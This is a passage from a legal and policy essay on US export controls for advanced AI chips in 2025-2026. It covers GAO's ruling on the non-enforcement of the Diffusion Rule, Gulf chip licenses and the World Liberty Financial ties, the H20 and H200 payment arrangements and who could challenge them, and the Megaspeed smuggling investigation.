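GAO answered on May 12, 2026, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (decision B-337935). The decision treated the planned rescission separately from the order not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. Commerce had not begun the formal steps of repeal, so GAO had no rescission to review. The order was already in effect, and it met the definition of a rule because it applied to everyone the Diffusion Rule covered, concerned future conduct and changed government policy.

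Commerce replied that the press release was a first step and not a final decision, citing a test courts use to decide when someone may sue an agency. GAO rejected the test because congressional oversight doesn't depend on whether a private party can sue. It also noted that the order had no next step, since Commerce had not asked for comments or called it a draft.

Commerce's better argument was that it had merely used its discretion over enforcement. GAO had accepted a similar argument when the Education Department spared student borrowers the harshest consequences of missed payments for a year. It found that the borrowers' obligations had not changed, because payments remained due and interest kept growing. Commerce, by contrast, had set aside a whole set of licensing requirements for everyone, with no end date. GAO also quoted Commerce's claim that non-enforcement would have a "significant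 positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which was hard to reconcile with calling it an internal matter.

GAO's distinction is sensible, although it may be hard to apply in closer cases. A government that can suspend any regulation by announcing that it won't enforce it has little reason to formally repeal one. But Commerce was right that the regulation itself had not changed, which leaves exporters at legal risk. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect and that ECRA's limitation period is five years. A later administration could in theory pursue companies that had relied on the press release. The companies would have a good defense, but they might have to raise it in an enforcement case.

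### What the finding could compel

Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on May 18. The Senate has in the past treated the publication of a GAO opinion as a substitute for the submission an agency failed to make, so the printing can start the period for a fast-track resolution.

Similar findings have had mixed results. In a 2012 dispute over welfare policy, the House voted 250 to 164 for disapproval after a GAO opinion, but the Senate took no further action, according to *GAO CRA Opinions and Related Action on Joint Resolutions of Disapproval* (2025), from Senator Schiff's office. In 2018, Congress used a GAO opinion to overturn guidance on car loans. Trump signed the resolution, but the guidance dated from the Obama years, so he was not giving up a policy of his own.

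GAO can't order Commerce to submit anything. The Congressional Review Act also bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it, and most courts have read this to bar suits over a failure to submit. Other suits would probably fail too. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states lacked standing to make the government arrest more people, and anyone suing to make BIS enforce its rules more strictly would face much the same objection.

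If Congress passed a disapproval resolution, the non-enforcement policy would lose its legal effect, and BIS could not reissue it in substantially the same form. BIS would still choose which cases to bring, so it could leave the rule unenforced without announcing it. Warren and ten other senators had already introduced a resolution against a different BIS decision, the one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule. That resolution, the U.S. Senate's *S. J. Res. 112* (2026), reached the Senate calendar.

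### The disputed gap for Chinese subsidiaries

The Diffusion Rule kept the 2023 requirement of a license for selling advanced AI chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It moved the part covering the most powerful chips into the rule's new paragraph on worldwide licensing, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026). When BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, an exporter could reasonably wonder whether BIS would still enforce the older requirement for those chips.

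An anonymous paper dated Friday, May 29, 2026, circulated in Washington and claimed that "the floodgates have quietly opened". That Sunday, BIS published *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which stated that the 2023 requirement still applied and that non-enforcement had only ever covered the Diffusion Rule's additions. On June 17, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance also covered products containing the chips, such as servers.

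It is unclear how many chips Chinese firms bought in the meantime. One unnamed industry source told Reuters that the number was in the hundreds of thousands (Freifeld and Potkin, 2026). Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for it, because Commerce had already imposed the license requirement on the company by letter. If so, Nvidia could not have made such sales directly. But such a letter binds only its recipient, and server makers and distributors resell Nvidia's chips. The estimate is therefore possible but weakly supported.

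*Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, took the guidance as an admission that BIS had failed to enforce its controls. It noted that BIS had told data centers they could keep running chips they already had, which suggested that some had bought them without the required license. BIS said it had only clarified a requirement dating from 2023. But The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* described officials' worry that Chinese companies had bought the chips legally, and Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that officials disagreed over whether a gap in the rules had existed.

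BIS probably has the better reading of the regulation, since the license requirement was never removed. Its account of what exporters knew is less convincing, because the May 2025 press release rejected the whole Diffusion Rule without exempting the older requirements inside it. Hogan Lovells adds that the move made the license requirement stricter. Under the 2023 version, a seller needed a license only if it knew who the buyer's parent was, but BIS can now penalize a seller who didn't know.

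A second gap concerned chips that Chinese firms design and have made in Taiwan. Huawei had used a front company to order what may have been millions of chips from TSMC. In response, BIS told chip factories in January 2025 to presume that an advanced chip needs a license unless they have checked the customer. This presumption relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement. In a July 17, 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren argued that non-enforcement of the rule had left factories free to supply unvetted intermediaries again. Kessler had testified that supplying a Chinese front company would violate the controls, but according to Warren, he had not confirmed that BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement meant to catch such companies.

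Warren asked for BIS's letters, license records and draft guidance by August 7, using a provision of ECRA that entitles the senior minority member of the responsible committee to information obtained under the export regulations. This right is valuable because a minority party usually can't issue subpoenas. In August, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, also asked the administration to enforce the factory rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

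### Chips for the Gulf

Chip sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia had required licenses since 2023, and they still did after the Diffusion Rule ended. Ending the rule removed the published cap on how many chips the two countries could buy, so they had to negotiate the number with Washington.

Trump was in Riyadh on the day of the press release. Nvidia announced there that it would sell 18,000 of its GB300 chips to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, as the first part of a much larger order. Two days later in Abu Dhabi, Trump and the Emirati president unveiled plans for G42, an Emirati AI company, to build a data center campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there.

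The licenses came later than these plans and covered fewer chips. Microsoft disclosed that in September 2025 it had received licenses for GB300s equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s for its Emirati data centers. In November, Commerce approved exports to G42 and Humain. A Fudan University analysis puts the quantity at up to 35,000 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, or their equivalent. A Blackwell scores more than twice as high as an H100, so 35,000 of them in one country would have exceeded the Diffusion Rule's basic cap.

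Commerce made the approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements. The UAE had also agreed to remove Huawei equipment and pledged to invest about $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, according to Fudan. The pledge is so large relative to the Emirati economy that it is better to treat it as an ambition than as the amount the UAE will actually invest.

The administration had a serious case for the deals. If the United States refused, the Gulf states had the money to build with Chinese chips as soon as good ones became available, and American companies would lose sales and influence. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that smuggling was easy to detect because an inspector could visit a data center and count the server racks. Such a visit would reveal missing hardware but not a Chinese company renting the chips remotely, so the conditions on customers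 matter as much as those on equipment. Without the full license terms, outsiders can't tell how strict those conditions are.

### The Emirati money in World Liberty Financial

World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company that members of the Trump family founded in 2024 with the family of Steve Witkoff, now a presidential envoy. On January 31, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that an investment company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed had agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million. Eric Trump, the president's son, reportedly signed the agreement four days before the 2025 inauguration. Half the money was due up front, including $187 million for Trump family entities and at least $31 million for entities linked to the Witkoffs. Sheikh Tahnoon is the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser. He also chairs G42, which later received the chip license.

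World Liberty announced a separate deal on May 1, 2025, two weeks before Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. MGX, a state-backed Emirati fund that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, would use World Liberty's digital token, USD1, to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. World Liberty could profit even though the investment was in Binance, because a token's issuer normally keeps the interest on the dollar held in reserve for each token. At 4 percent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation.

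The White House denied any conflict of interest, saying that Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and that he acted in the public interest. Trump told reporters that he didn't know about the investment and that his sons handled the business. World Liberty said that neither Trump nor Witkoff had been involved in the sale of the stake, and that the deal had nothing to do with chips.

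The timing is consistent with a trade of money for chips but doesn't prove one. The Biden administration had also licensed some chips for Microsoft's data centers in the UAE, and a president with no financial interest could have wanted to attract Emirati investment and keep the UAE from turning to Huawei. Still, the man reported to have bought nearly half of a Trump family company chaired a company that was seeking a favorable decision from the administration, and the public learned of the purchase only after the license was granted.

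### Which rules cover a president's own money

The criminal conflict-of-interest statute forbids executive branch officials to work on matters that affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse or minor child. A BIS official who owned shares in G42 could not lawfully handle its license. Congress excluded the president and vice president from the statute's definitions. One reason for the exclusion is that a president can't easily hand a constitutional duty to someone else. Even without it, the statute might not cover World Liberty, because a license for G42 doesn't obviously change the value of a company in which G42's chairman has invested, and the interests of adult sons don't count.

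A bribery case would need proof that someone promised chips in return for the investment. *Trump v. United States* (2024) made such a case harder to bring by giving former presidents broad immunity for official acts and limiting how prosecutors can use evidence of those acts. The annual financial disclosures that presidents must file list their assets and income, but not the other investors in a family company.

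The Constitution's Foreign Emoluments Clause fits the allegation more closely. It bars federal officeholders from accepting a present or "Emolument" of any kind from a "King, Prince, or foreign State" without the consent of Congress. A plaintiff would have to show that Sheikh Tahnoon's money counts as the UAE's and that a payment for a share of a business is an emolument. In Trump's first term, the Justice Department argued that the word covers only payment for a president's services, not ordinary business income. Two trial judges disagreed and read it to include almost any profit or gain.

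No appeals court settled the question, because the suits of that period stalled over standing. The D.C. Circuit held in 2020 that 215 members of Congress could not sue over Trump's foreign business income, since they were a minority and the injury belonged to Congress as a whole. An appeals court in New York let hotels and restaurants sue on the ground that Trump's businesses took their customers, and a similar suit by Maryland and the District of Columbia also proceeded. In January 2021, after Trump left office, the Supreme Court ordered lower courts to dismiss both cases as moot.

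A rival issuer of digital tokens might have standing under the New York court's theory if it could show that MGX would otherwise have used its product. A successful lawsuit might force the president to give up the income, but it would not cancel G42's license, which a court would treat as a separate decision under a separate law.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, could examine how BIS handled the license. The Commerce Department's inspector general can demand records and report to Congress but can't overturn a decision, and no inspector general has authority over the president. They are also less independent in practice than in law. In January 2025, Trump removed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge ruled the removals unlawful that September but declined to reinstate those who had sued, partly because Trump could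 give notice and remove them again.

ECRA has no rule on the president's finances, and it doesn't require a president to disclose a business tie to a license applicant, step aside from the decision or explain it to anyone. It requires BIS to keep license information confidential in most cases, which protects companies' trade secrets but also hides the terms of an approval. The provision that Warren used gives the minority access to that information. However, members of Congress may not disclose it, including anything troubling in G42's license file, unless the full committee decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest.

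## Export licenses for Nvidia's H20 and H200 in return for payments

In August 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H20 chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. That December, he announced a similar arrangement for the more powerful H200, at 25 percent. These payments were an open condition of the licenses, whereas a link between the Emirati investment and G42's license is only suspected. The money was also meant for the Treasury, not for Trump or his family, so the objection is different from the one about World Liberty. Here the objection is that Congress banned fees for export licenses and the Constitution bans taxes on exports. But the companies that pay want the licenses, so they have little reason to sue, and almost anyone else who sued would struggle to prove an injury.

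### From 15 percent to 25 percent

About three months after the April 2025 letter that stopped H20 sales, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume them, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Trump said that in return he wanted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "to pay us as a country something". Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales, and AMD, which also designs AI chips, agreed to the same share. Nvidia sold only about $60 million of H20s under the licenses it received that month, so the government's share would have come to about $9 million.

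In December Trump offered similar terms for the H200, a much more powerful chip, at 25 percent. He said "the same approach" would apply to AMD, Intel and other companies (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). Huang described the bargaining a year later in an interview under oath with the leaders of two House committees, and the transcript has been released (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). Trump opened at 50 percent, Huang suggested 15, and Trump decided on 25 (Cameron, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, 2026). Huang told the lawmakers he would have liked a lower figure but access to China was "a big gift".

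Trump said the sales would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Kessler argued in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Huang estimated that the Chinese market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year, and sales there would fund a lot of research.

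Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected to the H20 deal, saying that export controls "aren't bargaining chips". A payment to the Treasury doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese military. But if officials had already judged the H200 safe enough to sell, charging for the license did no further harm to security. When the government charges for a license, however, outsiders can't easily tell whether officials made that judgment before considering the payment.

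### Why the chips have to pass through the United States

Unlike the H20 terms, the H200 arrangement rests on published rules, in two measures that took effect on the same day.

On January 14, 2026, Trump signed Proclamation 11,002, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). Starting January 15, it put a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of a product if the secretary of commerce finds that the imports threaten national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also took effect that day, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for H200s and similar chips going to China and Macau.

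TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and shipping it directly to China would avoid a US tariff, which applies only to imports. BIS dealt with this by giving the easier review only to exports from the United States. Shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial, as the law firm Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before they leave. Nvidia therefore has to import the chips from Taiwan, pay the tariff, and wait for the tests before sending them to China.

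Officially, the tests verify the chips' performance and security. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, and the H200 scores almost 16,000, the same as the H100. BIS can supervise an American laboratory more easily than a foreign one. But Nvidia had already sold the H200 around the world, so the tests are unlikely to reveal much new about it. According to press reporting quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it is "widely accepted" that the chips are sent through the United States so that the government can collect its 25 percent.

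The exemptions support that view. The tariff doesn't apply to chips for American data centers, research, startups, consumer products, industry or government, or for any other use that the secretary of commerce decides will strengthen the American technology supply chain. The law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* therefore describes it as a tariff on chips not intended for use in the United States.

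The proclamation also rules out drawback, the refund importers can normally claim when they re-export goods. With drawback, Nvidia could have recovered nearly all of the duty on chips that went on to China, and the arrangement would have raised very little money. Trump had also barred drawback on steel and aluminum tariffs, so this clause is weak evidence of his motive.

Suppose Nvidia ships 1,000 H200s and declares a value of $30,000 each. That price is hypothetical, but it makes the arithmetic easy:

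*duty = 1,000 chips × $30,000 × 25% = $7.5 million*

The H20 terms would have given the government $4.5 million from a sale of the same size. Nvidia owes the tariff before the chips reach the buyer, and if China turns them away, it can't recover the tariff by exporting them to another buyer. If the declared value equals the sale price, Nvidia would have to charge $40,000 per chip to keep $30,000 after the tariff.

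### What Nvidia has sold

BIS has approved the sale of many AI chips to China, but Nvidia has delivered few of them. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his authority under ECRA to publish confidential license records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

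Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s. At the hypothetical $30,000 each, the tariff on them would be about $4.4 billion. However, the records list the licenses as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026).

Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (2026). At the same assumed price, those 20,000 chips would be worth $600 million and yield $150 million in tariffs. Nvidia (2026) reported $89.0 billion in data center revenue for the quarter ending that July, so the sales would equal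 less than 1% of that. The company still forecast no data center revenue from China, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026).

By then, the main obstacle to H200 sales was China's own import policy. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese authorities license H200 imports case by case and require Chinese companies to keep most of the chips they can buy under American licenses outside the mainland. According to James, the American licenses allow each company up to 100,000 chips, and Chinese chip makers have already cornered the market. China has wanted its own chip industry for years, and the US government's reversals on the H20 gave it another reason to build one.

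Some of the American approvals may also have been hasty. Three unnamed people said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed them up, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published by the technology news site The Information. Even if true, the allegation doesn't show that anyone skipped a security check, since an official can have good reasons to hurry a slow agency.

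### The ban on license fees

Section 4815(c) of ECRA forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. It is probably the act's most useful provision for anyone challenging the payments.

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service, which analyzes legal questions for members of Congress, set out both sides and called most of the questions debatable or uncertain. Dong (2026), a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, was much more confident. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* calls the payments illegal and urges companies and states to sue over them.

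The H20 payment is easier to challenge than the H200 payment, because Trump openly tied it to the licenses and no statute authorized it. The government could argue that the ban covers charges for handling an application, whereas 15 percent of revenue is a charge on later sales. It could also argue that Nvidia agreed to pay. I doubt many judges would accept this, because BIS could then sell licenses at any price as long as it collected the money afterwards.

 

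The government has a better defense for the H200 payment because the 25 percent is an import tariff under a different law, and customs collects it instead of BIS. The tariff might also apply to some chips that stay in the United States, but it would not apply to any that Nvidia made in the United States and then sold to China. The Congressional Research Service says the phrase "in connection with" in the ban on fees arguably covers a fee charged under another statute, but it found no court decision interpreting the ban.

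Opponents can point out that the tariff and the license rule arrived together and use the same performance thresholds, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Dong argues that the government merely moved the point of collection from the licensing office to customs. That description is fair, but a judge might still conclude that Congress meant only ordinary application charges when it wrote the ban.

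A challenger would have to bring an ultra vires claim, and Dong argues that section 4815(c) is the kind of specific command that FedEx and Changji Esquel couldn't identify. This argument works well against the H20 payment. It is weaker against the H200 tariff, because the challenger would first have to persuade the court that an import duty is a license fee. The test requires a plain violation, so a judge who found that question close would have to rule for the government. Dong therefore seems too confident about the tariff.

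### Whether the tariff adjusts imports

Section 232 is a much safer basis for a tariff than IEEPA. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that Section 232 allows a president to charge license fees on imports, and in its 2026 ruling against the IEEPA tariffs it noted that Section 232 does authorize duties. The dispute is about whether this tariff adjusts imports.

According to the proclamation, the United States uses about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs. This dependence on foreign factories is dangerous because a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply. But a chip that stops at an American laboratory on its way to China doesn't increase that dependence. It enters the country only because BIS requires the stop, so the proclamation and the BIS requirement together increase imports. The Congressional Research Service suggests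 that the administration may be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", when the law allows it to impose tariffs to adjust imports.

The timing doesn't help the government's case either, because Trump announced the first version of the arrangement in August 2025, four months before the secretary of commerce delivered the findings that are supposed to justify the tariff. Section 232 requires the government to publish the secretary's report but sets no deadline, and in March 2026 the report did not appear to be public.

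The government's best reply is that the tariff is part of a larger plan. The secretary recommended starting with a narrow tariff while trade negotiations continued, followed by broader tariffs and relief for companies that invest in American production. Exempting chips for American data centers fits this plan, because taxing them would slow the construction it is meant to encourage. Nvidia could also avoid the tariff by making its China-bound chips in the United States. Courts have traditionally deferred to presidents under Section 232, although *Loper Bright* may have made them less likely to do so. This defense is reasonable for a general chip tariff, but it doesn't explain well why the only chips clearly subject to the tariff are ones leaving the country.

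### The power to tax

Dong also argues that the payments are unconstitutional regardless of how ECRA is interpreted, because only Congress can levy taxes. The Supreme Court has distinguished fees that cover the cost of a government service from charges that raise general revenue. Nvidia's payments are a share of its sales, which is unrelated to BIS's cost of reviewing a license application.

ECRA doesn't bar constitutional claims, which makes this argument attractive to a challenger who wants to avoid ultra vires review. The argument is strong for the H20, since the government could cite no law that let it collect the money. For the H200, the government can cite Section 232, so the constitutional question mostly becomes whether that statute authorizes the payments. The Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that a president who exceeds a statute doesn't automatically violate the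 Constitution. A court could therefore refuse to treat a dispute over the meaning of "adjust" in Section 232 as a constitutional case.

### The Export Clause

The Constitution also provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Congress can't waive this clause, so if the clause covers the H200 tariff, even a new law authorizing the payments would be unconstitutional.

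The Supreme Court has applied the clause to more than taxes on the goods themselves. It struck down a tax on bills of lading, the documents that accompany a shipment, and twice held that the government couldn't tax insurance on exports by sea. But it let the government tax the net income of a company that mostly exported, because that tax applied to all businesses alike. The government may also charge exporters for services it provides, as long as the charge roughly matches their use of those services. A tariff of 25% of a chip's value is hard to defend as a service charge, and the administration doesn't appear to have made that argument.

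The Export Clause argument is weak for the H20 because the chips traveled from Taiwan to China without entering any American state. The administration strengthened the argument by routing the H200 through the United States and charging the tariff on those chips because they are going to China.

The government can answer that customs collects the money when the chips arrive, not when they leave, and that the tariff would also cover chips imported for any domestic use that isn't exempt. It could also argue that chips passing through a laboratory are foreign goods in transit and were never exports of any state, but that would be hard to reconcile with taxing them as imports. Even Dong says only that the payments "may" violate the clause, and the Congressional Research Service considers the outcome uncertain. If a court judged the tariff by its practical effect rather than its label, as the Supreme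 Court has often done with taxes, the challengers would have a good chance of winning.

### Why the payers haven't sued

Nvidia and AMD could easily show an injury, since they owe the money. But they would be foolish to sue. If a court held that the government couldn't charge 25 percent, BIS could go back to refusing the licenses, and the companies would lose all of the sales. Huang even told the House committees that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted the same share of sales of its newer Blackwell chips.

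Anyone else has to show that the payment injured them. To show this, Dong cites Trump's remarks, which suggest that he wouldn't have allowed the sales without the money. On this theory, the illegal payment harms any company that loses business because of the licenses, and a ruling against the payment would end that harm.

The challenge to the fee is weakest on whether winning would help the plaintiff. The administration also says the sales are good for American technology, so it might drop the fee and keep issuing licenses, which would leave the plaintiff no better off. Huang's account of the bargaining could help either side, because it confirms that Trump wanted to be paid but also that he accepted half of what he first asked for.

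### The candidate plaintiffs

Chinese chip designers such as Huawei and Cambricon compete directly with the H200, and Dong considers their case the most straightforward. Other Chinese companies, including Changji Esquel and DJI, have sued in American courts. But Beijing already protects the chip designers by limiting H200 imports, so they would struggle to show that they lost many sales. Baidu, also on Dong's list, has a more obvious problem because BIS approved 43,000 American chips for it.

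Cloud companies looked like better plaintiffs in January 2026. Chinese firms that can't buy enough chips rent computing power abroad, and ByteDance has used both Amazon and Oracle. If those firms could buy H200s, they might rent less. Cloud companies wouldn't need to sell chips to sue, since the D.C. Circuit has let oil companies challenge a rule that helped biofuel producers. But in November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to block Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Cloud companies would struggle to show that the H200 licenses lost them customers if this rule already forbids them to serve those customers.

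Server makers are weaker candidates. They compete with Nvidia's complete systems, but they also build their own servers around Nvidia's chips, so more licenses could bring them more business. Dong acknowledges that it's unclear how much Dell, HPE and Supermicro have sold in this market.

OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers could argue that H200s help Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek build better models and take their customers. This argument is economically plausible but difficult to prove in court. A developer would have to show that particular chips are likely to improve a particular rival's models enough to reduce the developer's own sales, and very few chips have reached China so far.

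American customers who wait longer or pay more for Nvidia chips have a simpler complaint, as do companies such as Apple and Qualcomm that compete with Nvidia for TSMC's manufacturing capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule addresses both complaints by requiring exporters to certify that there is enough supply in the United States and that production for China won't divert foundry capacity. The certification doesn't prove that nobody was harmed, but a plaintiff would need evidence of harm, such as an order that Nvidia delayed to supply a Chinese buyer, and might have to get that evidence from Nvidia.

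A trade association can sue on behalf of its members only if at least one of them has standing, so a suit would still require an injured company. The Semiconductor Industry Association is an especially unlikely plaintiff, because Nvidia, AMD and Intel all belong to it.

Some possible plaintiffs would object to the fee and not to the licenses. Chinese buyers may pay more because of the tariff, but they want the chips and have no reason to put the licenses at risk. States that tax Nvidia's profits are more interesting. Most calculate a company's tax like this:

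*state tax = state rate × net income × (sales in the state ÷ sales everywhere)*

The payment lowers Nvidia's net income, and therefore the state taxes it owes. If the tariff cost Nvidia $150 million, a state with a 9 percent tax rate and a tenth of Nvidia's sales would lose $1.35 million. That loss is enough for standing if a court treats it as a direct loss of specific tax revenue. But in *United States v. Texas* the Supreme Court warned that standing becomes harder to show when a federal policy affects a state's revenue only indirectly.

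The states' theory also contradicts the one for competitors. A competitor has to argue that Trump wouldn't license the exports without the payment, while a state has to argue that he still would, because without the licenses Nvidia would earn less in China and probably owe the state less tax. Dong doesn't resolve this conflict.

A company that isn't on Dong's list might have a better case. The tariff's terms don't limit it to chips going to China, so an American firm that imported H200s, built them into servers and sold the servers in Brazil might also owe 25 percent, unless the secretary of commerce exempted it. That firm would have paid the tariff without getting a China license in return, so it would have an injury and a reason to sue. It couldn't easily rely on the ban on license fees, but it could challenge the tariff under Section 232 and the Export Clause.

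### The shareholders' suit and the questions from Congress

Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, claiming that the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) prohibits the government from requiring payments for export licenses. According to the Congressional Research Service, they asked for access to company records, not for an order ending the arrangement.

Delaware law lets shareholders inspect records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing by directors. A judge can grant or refuse access without deciding whether the payments are legal. If the records showed that Nvidia's directors knowingly approved unlawful payments, the shareholders could sue the directors on the company's behalf, and a court might then have to decide whether the payments were legal. That would take years, and it would be an odd way to settle the limits of presidential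 power because the government wouldn't be a defendant.

As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service thought that if nobody with standing sued, whether the arrangement continued might depend in practice on how Congress responded. One pending bill, H.R. 6875, would generally require Congress to approve licenses for certain chips going to China. Congress could also amend the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) to say whether officials may consider revenue, or a government stake in a company, in export decisions. In December 2026, Trump told the New York Post that he had thought about the government taking a stake in Nvidia.

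So far Congress has mostly obtained information. Mast's release of the license records showed which Chinese companies had received approvals, and Huang's interview revealed how he and Trump had settled on the rate. But Huang repeatedly said he couldn't remember important details of his contacts with the administration, and all four lawmakers in the room, two from each party, said they were dissatisfied with his answers, according to Cameron. Before the interview, White House lawyers had emailed Huang's team, confirming that Trump did not plan to assert executive privilege but urging Huang to consider how public disclosure could affect foreign policy or national security. Huang's lawyer said the White House had not instructed him to withhold anything.

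## The Megaspeed investigation and control over enforcement

The House committees also asked Huang about Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore that American investigators suspect of routing Nvidia chips to China. A license requirement does little if smugglers can safely ignore it, and the executive branch decides whom to investigate, blacklist, fine or charge. A president could therefore favor a company without licensing any exports if officials stopped pursuing a case.

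### The freedom not to enforce

BIS has agents who can ask companies for records and visit foreign buyers to check whether the chips are still there. It can also impose fines, and a committee of several departments can put a company on the Entity List. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. The president supervises all these officials. In *Trump v. United States*, the Supreme Court treated decisions about whom to investigate and prosecute as belonging only to the executive branch. It also held that prosecutors can't charge a former president over discussions with Justice Department officials.

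Courts almost never order an agency to enforce a law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners sued the Food and Drug Administration for refusing to act against states that used drugs for lethal injections, a purpose it hadn't approved. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they can't review such a refusal under the APA. Someone who wanted BIS to pursue a smuggler couldn't seek APA review at all, because ECRA excludes it, and would probably lack standing too.

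There are good reasons to let officials choose which cases to pursue. An agency with few agents can't pursue every tip, and suspects are better protected when politicians and business rivals can't force a prosecution. But outsiders usually can't tell whether officials dropped a case because the evidence was thin or because the seller had connections in the White House.

### What the government has confirmed

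The Department of Justice (2026) gave the most reliable account of the Megaspeed case in a joint statement with Commerce on November 17. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. As of early December 2026, the government had announced no charges against Megaspeed.

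*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's chief executive helped arrange $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips. If just a twentieth of those chips went to China, they would have been worth about as much as the H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had received under license by August 2026, assuming a price of $30,000 per H200.

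Buying the chips was not necessarily illegal. A company in Singapore could import them without a license unless it had a Chinese parent or the chips were really going to a destination that required one. Renting out the chips' computing power to Chinese customers over the internet was mostly lawful too. Investigators would therefore have to show who controlled Megaspeed or where the hardware went, and a criminal conviction would also require proof of willfulness.

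The joint statement gives no date or reason for the handover to the Justice Department. It defends the administration's wider record by citing seventeen defendants charged in six smuggling investigations and export penalties eighteen times those under Biden. Those figures make it hard to argue that the administration tolerates smuggling in general, but they are weaker evidence on whether it treated a case close to Nvidia differently.

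### The contacts of August 2025

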